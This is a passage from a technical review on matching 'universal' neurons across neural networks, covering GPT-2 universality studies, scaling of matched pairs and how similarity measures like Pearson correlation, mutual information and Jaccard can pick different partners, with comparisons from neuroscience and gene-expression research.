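At a threshold of 0.5, 5.71% of the neurons in the last checkpoint are universal, compared with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small. The two studies differ in at least three ways, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that one found more universality.

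First, they average at different stages. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess correlation over the four other models and then applied the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applied the threshold to each pair of models and then averaged the four percentages. Suppose a neuron has excess correlations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Its average is 0.475, so it isn't universal by the first method, but it counts as universal in two of the four comparisons by the second.

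The second method probably gives higher percentages. At 300,000 steps, 5.6% of neurons lie between 0.4 and 0.5 but only 3.3% between 0.5 and 0.6. Differences between models will therefore push more neurons above the threshold than below it.

Second, the 2025 models were only 75% trained. The share was still rising slowly, so 5.71% is probably too low for finished models. Third, 5 million tokens give noisier scores than 100 million, especially for neurons that rarely fire, and the two studies used different samples of text. One would have to run both calculations on the same models and text to find out how much each difference contributes.

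The 2025 study also found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. This is good evidence that the neurons are stable. It is weaker evidence that the matches are real, because the checkpoints come from the same training runs, so a pair that matched by chance could also persist if its neurons changed little.

### Matches in models of up to 30 billion parameters

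Dravid and colleagues compared networks that differed in much more than their random seed. They matched neurons between language models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, and did the same for image generators and other vision models. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour under Pearson correlation, and they used no rotated baseline or minimum score.

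The number of pairs grew as the neuron count raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. At that rate, a 50-fold increase in neurons gives roughly 7 to 15 times as many pairs, so the share of neurons that were paired fell to between a third and a seventh of its value in the smallest model.

The lines fit closely, with R² values around 0.99, but each was fitted to only three to six model sizes. With three points, a line with two free parameters fits almost any steady increase well. The agreement between different families is stronger evidence than the close fits. The exponents also stayed in a narrow range below 1 when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the matching rule to accept neurons that were among each other's several best partners.

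After shuffling, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and their number didn't grow systematically. Untrained networks also gave few pairs, with no consistent trend. A larger pool of candidates alone therefore doesn't explain the growth.

The shuffled count is surprisingly low. If the 1.6 billion scores between two networks of 40,000 neurons were independent random numbers, each would have a 1 in 79,999 chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, so the mutual rule would return about 20,000 pairs. The shuffled count is probably much lower because neurons within a network resemble each other. When one neuron correlates with a partner by chance, similar neurons do too, so many neurons share the same best partner, which can be matched with only one of them.

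The figure of 20 to 100 therefore estimates how many pairs would arise if the networks had nothing in common. It doesn't measure how many of the reported pairs are weak, because in the real comparison a neuron without a close counterpart can still be paired through a shared topic or a partly shared feature, and the mutual rule accepts that pair however low its correlation.

Comparing three model families gives some protection against chance pairs. Dravid and colleagues kept only neurons of the shared model that had partners in both other families. If each comparison had 100 chance pairs, each involving a random one of the shared model's 40,000 neurons, we would expect only 0.25 neurons to appear in both. The three-family counts followed the same kind of power law.

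The matched neurons also changed in a way that chance pairs would not. In larger Pythia models, more of their strongest activations came from code and mathematics, relative to how common such text was. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no comparable shift.

To explain the sublinear growth, Dravid and colleagues suppose that a network has a limited capacity to give features their own neurons. The feature with rank r has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with β greater than 1. Its isolation $s_r$ is the ratio of feature variance to interference described earlier, measured in its clearest neuron. The network maximises

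$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so $1+s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$. The total isolation then grows as $r_0^\beta$. Since the budget grows in proportion to N, the cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features isolated well enough to produce a match. If β is 2, a network with 100 times the neurons has only 10 times the matches.

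The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, so the model could have fitted any exponent between 0 and 1. They simulated pairs of networks with known values of β, and the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. This result supports the procedure more than the theory, because they built the predicted isolation into the simulated neurons.

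DINOv3, the successor to the image model DINOv2, was an exception because its number of matches did not rise steadily with model size. Its training adds constraints that push internal representations towards the statistics they had earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are distributed across neurons. If so, the growth in matches depends on the training method as well as model size.

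### Ablation as an outside check

The matching and all three baselines use only recorded activations. Ablation provides different evidence by setting a neuron's output to zero and measuring how the network's predictions change.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, removing all universal neurons at once, about 5% of the total, substantially changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss, the model's average prediction error. Removing them from the first layer alone had a much larger effect than from any later layer. The pattern was similar with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

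The comparison with other neurons is harder to interpret. The study reports that removing *all* non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that removing about 95% of GPT2-small's hidden neurons has almost no effect, which is hard to believe. The study also calls these neurons a "control", so the experiment may have removed only a sample of them.

Universal neurons may also matter more for reasons unrelated to having counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues found that they tend to have large weights, and removing any neuron with large weights is likely to have a large effect. A fairer control would use the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, with similar weights and activation sizes. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average instead of zero would also help, because zero can be an unusual value for a neuron that is normally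 active.

Dravid and colleagues used a different outside check for their JavaScript neuron. They continued training a GPT-2 model on functions that the neuron had selected from a mixed set of code, then measured the model's perplexity on new JavaScript (lower is better). Perplexity was 3.02, compared with 3.01 after training on the true JavaScript functions, 3.23 with functions selected by an unmatched neuron, and 3.59 with a random selection. This confirms that the neuron is selective, but the test covered only one neuron and didn't involve its partner.

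Neither check shows that two paired neurons have the same function. To test that, one could remove a neuron from network A and its partner from network B, and compare how the two networks' predictions change on the same text. If the match is real, the changes should be more alike than when the neuron is paired with others in B that have similar weights and firing rates.

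## When do the measures choose different partners?

If a neuron has a near-copy in the other network, almost any measure will find it. For neurons without one, different measures can give different partners, and it is still unclear how often this happens in practice.

### Seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same

Li and colleagues paired neurons across two image networks by correlation, then repeated the pairing with mutual information. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1, the first layer, stayed the same. They called the overall results "qualitatively the same" and concluded that correlation adequately measures the similarity between two neurons.

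For several pairs of channels from the first two layers, some highly correlated and some not, they also plotted one channel's activations against the other's at every position in 5,000 random images. A strong relation that correlation missed might appear in the plot as a curve or a V shape. They judged the distributions simple enough for correlation to find matching units.

This is convincing for the best pairs, because two random lists of eight channels from the 96 would share fewer than one channel on average. But the best pairs have correlations close to 1, where the measures are least likely to disagree.

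Li and colleagues show only the eight best and eight worst pairs in conv1 and conv2, and don't say how many channels in a whole layer changed partners. Even if the eight best pairs were a random sample, one change in eight would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 53%. That change may not involve a new partner, because a pair that drops from eighth place to ninth also leaves the list.

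A handful of plots also can't rule out strong relations in other pairs that correlation misses, since Conv1 alone has 9,216 possible pairs. The printed lists come from best-partner pairing, so they don't show whether a one-to-one assignment would change under a different measure.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over from a convolutional network to language models. Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 results and those in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* are based on Pearson correlation, so they don't show which partners another measure would have chosen.

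### Five constructed pairs under five measures

Constructed pairs show where disagreement can arise. The table scores five kinds of pair from the earlier sections:

| Pair | Pearson | Mutual information (nats) | Normalised mutual information | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested firing: one neuron fires on 1% of inputs, the other on those and another 3% | 0.49 | 0.034 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
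| Sign split: ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) | −0.47 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Rare identical: both fire on the same 0.1% of inputs | 1.00 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared outlier: unrelated except for extreme values on the same 0.1% of tokens | 0.71 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Shared domain: each fires independently on half of code tokens, and code is 12% of the data | 0.47 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

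Normalised mutual information uses only whether each neuron fires. For the shared outlier, a neuron counts as firing in the last three columns when its activation is in its top 5%. In the nested, rare and shared-domain pairs, the neurons always fire at the same strength.

Pearson correlation ranks the rare identical pair first and the sign-split pair last. Mutual information swaps these two, with the rare identical pair tied for last with the shared outlier. Any fixed cut-off would therefore select very different pairs under the two measures.

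This doesn't yet show that a neuron's best partner would change, because best-partner pairing only compares candidates for the same neuron. The next table gives a neuron A two candidates in each row. It lists the first candidate's score and then the second's, with the higher one in bold:

| Neuron A and its two candidates | Pearson | Mutual information (nats) | Normalised mutual information | Jaccard |
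|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs. The first candidate fires on all of those and 300 others, the second on 45 of those and 55 others. | **0.49** / 0.44 | **0.034** / 0.015 | **0.35** / 0.27 | 0.25 / **0.29** |
| A fires on 0.1% of inputs. The first fires on half of those and nothing else, the second on all of those and 19 times as many others. | **0.71** / 0.22 | 0.0036 / **0.0039** | **0.62** / 0.14 | **0.50** / 0.05 |
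| A fires on half of inputs. The first also fires on half and agrees with A on 90% of inputs, while the second always does the opposite of A. | **0.80** / −1.00 | 0.37 / **0.69** | 0.53 / **1.00** | **0.82** / 0.00 |
| A has extreme values on 0.1% of tokens. The first shares only those, while the second has no extreme values but a correlation of 0.9 with A on all other tokens. | **0.71** / 0.48 | 0.008 / **0.83** | 0.00 / **0.37** | 0.04 / **0.46** |
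| A fires on half of code tokens. The first fires independently on half of code tokens, the second on a quarter of A's tokens and nothing else. | 0.47 / **0.49** | **0.053** / 0.044 | 0.23 / **0.33** | **0.33** / 0.25 |

The measures disagree in every row. Only Pearson correlation pairs A with the neuron that has nothing but extreme values in common with it. Both versions of mutual information pair A with the neuron that always does the opposite. In the last row, mutual information and Jaccard pair A with a neuron that shares only its topic, rather than with one that fires only when A does.

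In the second row, mutual information with A is higher for a neuron that fires on 20 times as many inputs as A than for one that fires on half of the inputs that A fires on and no others. A is always silent when the broad neuron is silent, which is the case for 98% of inputs, but A may still fire when the narrow neuron is silent. The broad neuron would score higher until it fired on about 27 times as many inputs as A.

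Two measures that rank pairs of neurons in the same order can still produce different one-to-one assignments, because an assignment depends on the sum of the scores. The other two pairing rules use only the order of the scores, so they choose the same partners with either measure. Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, and so do Pearson correlation and mutual information if the activations are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated.

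If A has an exact copy, every measure gives the copy the top score, though another neuron may tie with it. Under mutual information, a neuron that always does the opposite of A scores as high as the copy. The measures also agree if all the neurons fire equally often and at constant strength, and every candidate overlaps with A more than chance would predict, because all the scores in the table then rise with the number of inputs on which both neurons fire. The measures can therefore disagree only if firing rate, strength or sign varies, or if a candidate overlaps with A less than chance would predict.

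### Sanity checks from research on neuron explanations

Researchers who describe neurons in words have a similar problem, because they need to score how well a description fits a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such scores. It treats a description as a second activation vector, with a 1 for each input that contains the described concept and a 0 for the rest, so scoring a description amounts to comparing two neurons, one of which is either on or off.

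They propose two sanity checks, which both start from a description that fits the neuron:

- The missing labels test turns a random half of the description's 1s into 0s, which makes it too narrow.
- The extra labels test turns random 0s into 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which makes it too broad.

A good score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on image and language models, including GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

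Five scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, Jaccard, Dice and the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure for classifiers that detect rare cases. Simple matching (called accuracy in the paper) and Spearman correlation failed both tests. If a neuron fires on 0.1% of inputs and the description fits perfectly, removing half of the labels lowers Jaccard from 1 to 0.5 but simple matching only from 1 to 0.9995.

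We can calculate how some scores outside the 18 tested would do on such perfectly matched neurons. The overlap coefficient stays at 1 in both tests, so it fails both. Plain mutual information has a maximum of 0.69 nats for two on/off variables. For a neuron that fires on 0.01% of inputs, it falls by less than 0.001 of that maximum in either test, so it also fails both. Normalised mutual information falls from 1 to about 0.64 in one test and 0.63 in the other, so it passes both.

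Oikarinen and colleagues simulated neurons and labels whose values are all 0 or 1. For such data, Spearman correlation equals Pearson correlation if tied values share their average rank. But at a firing rate of 1%, they report a drop of 0.147 for Pearson in the missing labels test and only 0.008 for Spearman. Their code probably handled ties differently, which may exaggerate Spearman's weakness.

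The choice of inputs can also make a good measure fail. To save labelling effort, some studies calculate the correlation on a mixture of random inputs and the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. With 25 of each, Pearson correlation failed the extra labels test because few of the inputs could show that a description was too broad. The same would happen when pairing neurons if the probe dataset consisted largely of the inputs that activate one neuron most strongly.

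Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scores on neurons with a known role, mostly neurons in the final layer that stand for one image category or one word. They scored every neuron against every candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs came out on top, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Averaged over ten set-ups, the results were:

| Score | Result |
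|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 |
| Jaccard and Dice | 0.81 |
| Simple matching | 0.72 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 |

Cosine similarity did almost as well as Pearson correlation, but it depends on each neuron's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores didn't change. (These figures come from their table. Their text gives 99% and 1%.)

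The sanity checks apply well to pairing because they depend only on the arithmetic of two vectors. The ranking is weaker evidence, because descriptions in these tests are usually on or off, whereas a neuron in another network also varies in strength and has its own noise. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones. Even two scores that pass both checks can choose different partners, as Pearson and Jaccard do in three rows of the table of candidates.

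### Firing rate as a confounder in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long compared pairs of biological neurons by the timing of their spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Studies of the developing retina commonly used the correlation index, which measures how much more often than usual one neuron fires just before or after the other. Cutts and Eglen (2014) showed in *Detecting Pairwise Correlations in Spike Trains* that this index depends heavily on firing rate.

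Even for a neuron paired with an exact copy of itself, the index depends on how often the neuron fires. If spikes count as simultaneous when they are within 0.05 seconds of each other and the recording is long, the formula that Cutts and Eglen derive gives an index of about 11 for a neuron that fires randomly at an average of once per second, and about 101 for one that averages once every ten seconds. The less active neuron scores about nine times as high, although both pairs match perfectly.

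The same flaw would affect any score for artificial neurons that divides how often two neurons fire together by how often they would do so by chance. Two identical neurons would score 100 at a firing rate of 1% and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Plain mutual information has the opposite bias, since identical neurons score lower the more rarely they fire.

Cutts and Eglen proposed a replacement, the spike time tiling coefficient:

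$$\text{STTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_A - T_B}{1 - P_A T_B} + \frac{P_B - T_A}{1 - P_B T_A}\right)$$

$P_A$ is the share of A's spikes that fall close to a spike of B, and $T_B$ is the share of the recording that lies close to a spike of B. If the neurons are unrelated, the two shares should be about equal, so the coefficient is about zero. Identical neurons score 1 at any firing rate.

We can also apply the coefficient to artificial neurons by replacing "close to a spike" with "on the same input". In the nested pair from the first table, B fires on all of A's inputs, so $P_A$ is 1 and $P_B$ is 0.25, while the firing rates $T_A$ and $T_B$ are 0.01 and 0.04. The coefficient is 0.62, compared with a phi of 0.49 and a Jaccard index of 0.25, so it penalises a difference in firing rate less than the other two measures do.

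Cutts and Eglen tested each of 35 measures on up to 7,640 pairs of simulated spike trains. They numbered the measures randomly so that they wouldn't know which one they were judging. Only four had all the properties they considered necessary, such as not depending on the length of the recording. These included their own coefficient and Pearson correlation on spike counts per time bin. They still preferred their own, partly because they think shared silence shouldn't count as correlation.

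That objection to Pearson correlation matters less for artificial neurons that fire rarely, because shared silence hardly affects their score. The problem with firing rates applies directly to artificial neurons. But spikes, unlike artificial activations, don't vary in strength, so these tests can't show whether a measure should take strength into account.

When Cutts and Eglen reanalysed data from seven earlier studies with their coefficient, some of the conclusions changed significantly. *Synchrony, oscillations, and phase relationships in collective neuronal activity* later compared a large set of measures for groups of neurons and found none that was best overall.

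One practical response is to use two measures. *Acute DOI exposure drives cortical hyperexcitability and functional network remodeling*, a study of a psychedelic drug's effects on the cortex, calculated both Pearson correlation and the tiling coefficient because firing rates might change sharply between conditions. It kept the strongest 10% of connections under each measure, which avoids the need for equivalent cut-offs on different scales. Studies of artificial neurons could likewise compare equally long lists of the best pairs under each measure.

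### Correlation and mutual information in gene data

Geneticists, who look for genes whose activity rises and falls together across samples, have compared correlation and mutual information on a much larger scale than Li and colleagues did. *Comparison of co-expression measures* (Song, Langfelder and Horvath, 2012) tested both measures on eight data sets from yeast, mice and humans.

They simulated pairs of jointly Gaussian variables and found a formula that accurately predicts a normalised form of mutual information from the correlation and the number of samples. The two measures were also closely related in the real data, because most pairs of genes had a linear or at least a steadily rising or falling relationship. They concluded that correlation can safely replace mutual information for this purpose.

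Their preferred measure was the biweight midcorrelation, a version of correlation based on medians that limits the influence of extreme values. It doesn't work for sparse ReLU neurons because it divides by the median distance from the median, which is zero for any neuron that is silent on more than half of its inputs.

*Comparison of co-expression measures* shows that agreement between mutual information and the biweight midcorrelation varied across eight data sets. Disagreements were often due to errors in mutual information. In some of the paper's examples, it reacted to outliers or missed linear relations that the biweight midcorrelation detected.

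The sensitivity to outliers seems to contradict the table of candidates, where mutual information did not pick the neuron that shared only extreme values, but the estimator may explain the difference. Song and colleagues divided each gene's range into bins of equal width. If a neuron's ordinary activations lie between −4 and 4 and its extreme ones are at 50, twenty equal bins would put nearly all the ordinary values into three bins. The estimate would then lose much of the relation between ordinary values but still reflect the shared extreme values. Bins that each hold 5% of the activations, as Li and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

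This evidence applies least well to artificial neurons. Genes may mostly have steadily rising or falling relationships, but ReLU neurons that split a direction by sign do not. Gene studies also tend to have few samples, which makes non-linear relationships hard to detect, whereas researchers can record neurons on millions of tokens. *Comparison of co-expression measures* reports simulations in which non-linear measures did better as the number of samples grew.

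Song and colleagues also checked their results independently, which studies of paired neurons usually have no way to do. They grouped genes with each measure and looked at whether the genes in a group had related biological functions. Groups based on the biweight midcorrelation did better on this check than groups based on mutual information.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test for language models would need to count how many partners change and then check which measure's choices are better. It could work as follows:

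1. Take two networks that differ only in their random seed, such as two of the GPT2-medium models that Gurnee and colleagues used. Add a pair of ReLU models, which have a natural firing threshold, and a pair of gated models, where a neuron's sign is arbitrary.
2. Run both networks of each pair on the same 100 million tokens, leave out the first token of each sequence, and randomly divide the documents into two halves.
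3. On each half, find every neuron's best partner by Pearson correlation, by plain and normalised mutual information, and by Jaccard and phi.
4. For each pair of measures, report how often they choose the same partner, separately for neurons that fire on more than 10% of tokens, on 1% to 10%, on 0.1% to 1%, and so on.
5. Where two measures disagree, use evidence other than the scores to decide between their choices.

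Comparing the partners chosen on the two halves of the data shows how much disagreement comes from chance. If Pearson correlation chooses the same partner on both halves for only 85% of the neurons in a band, 80% agreement between Pearson and Jaccard is almost as high as one could expect. With 50 million tokens in each half, a neuron that fires on one token in 500,000 would still fire about 100 times.

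Some changes of partner would also be harmless, such as a switch between two nearly identical neurons in network B. One could count two choices as the same if, for example, their correlation within B is above 0.9.

Pairing neurons by mutual information is computationally feasible, although a histogram estimate takes about 441 times as long as correlation. For two GPT2-medium models and 100 million tokens, the estimate would take about 100 days on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Comparing each layer only with its counterpart and the layers on either side would reduce this to about 12 days.

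The last step is the hardest because the obvious tests favour particular measures. The ablation test from the previous section, which compares the effects of removing each paired neuron, favours firing overlap. Removing a ReLU neuron changes nothing on tokens where it doesn't fire, so two neurons that fire on the same tokens tend to have similar effects.

Another option is to replace the partner's activation with a value predicted from A's activation on the same token, and measure how much the second network's loss rises. A linear prediction favours Pearson correlation, because it leaves a share 1 − r² of the partner's variance unexplained. A fairer version would divide A's activations into bins and use the partner's average activation in each bin as the prediction, which can also capture curved relations.

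A third test could use the neurons' outgoing weights instead of their activations, comparing which output tokens each neuron makes more likely. If a pair does well on all three tests, the match would be unlikely to be just an artifact of the score used to select it.

With 1,000 contested neurons in a firing-rate band, the share that one measure wins would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points if the contests are independent. Li and colleagues' conclusion from image networks would also hold for language models if few neurons changed partners and no measure won clearly more often. If many rarely firing neurons changed partners and one measure won consistently, researchers would need to recalculate published counts of shared neurons, starting with the rarely firing ones.
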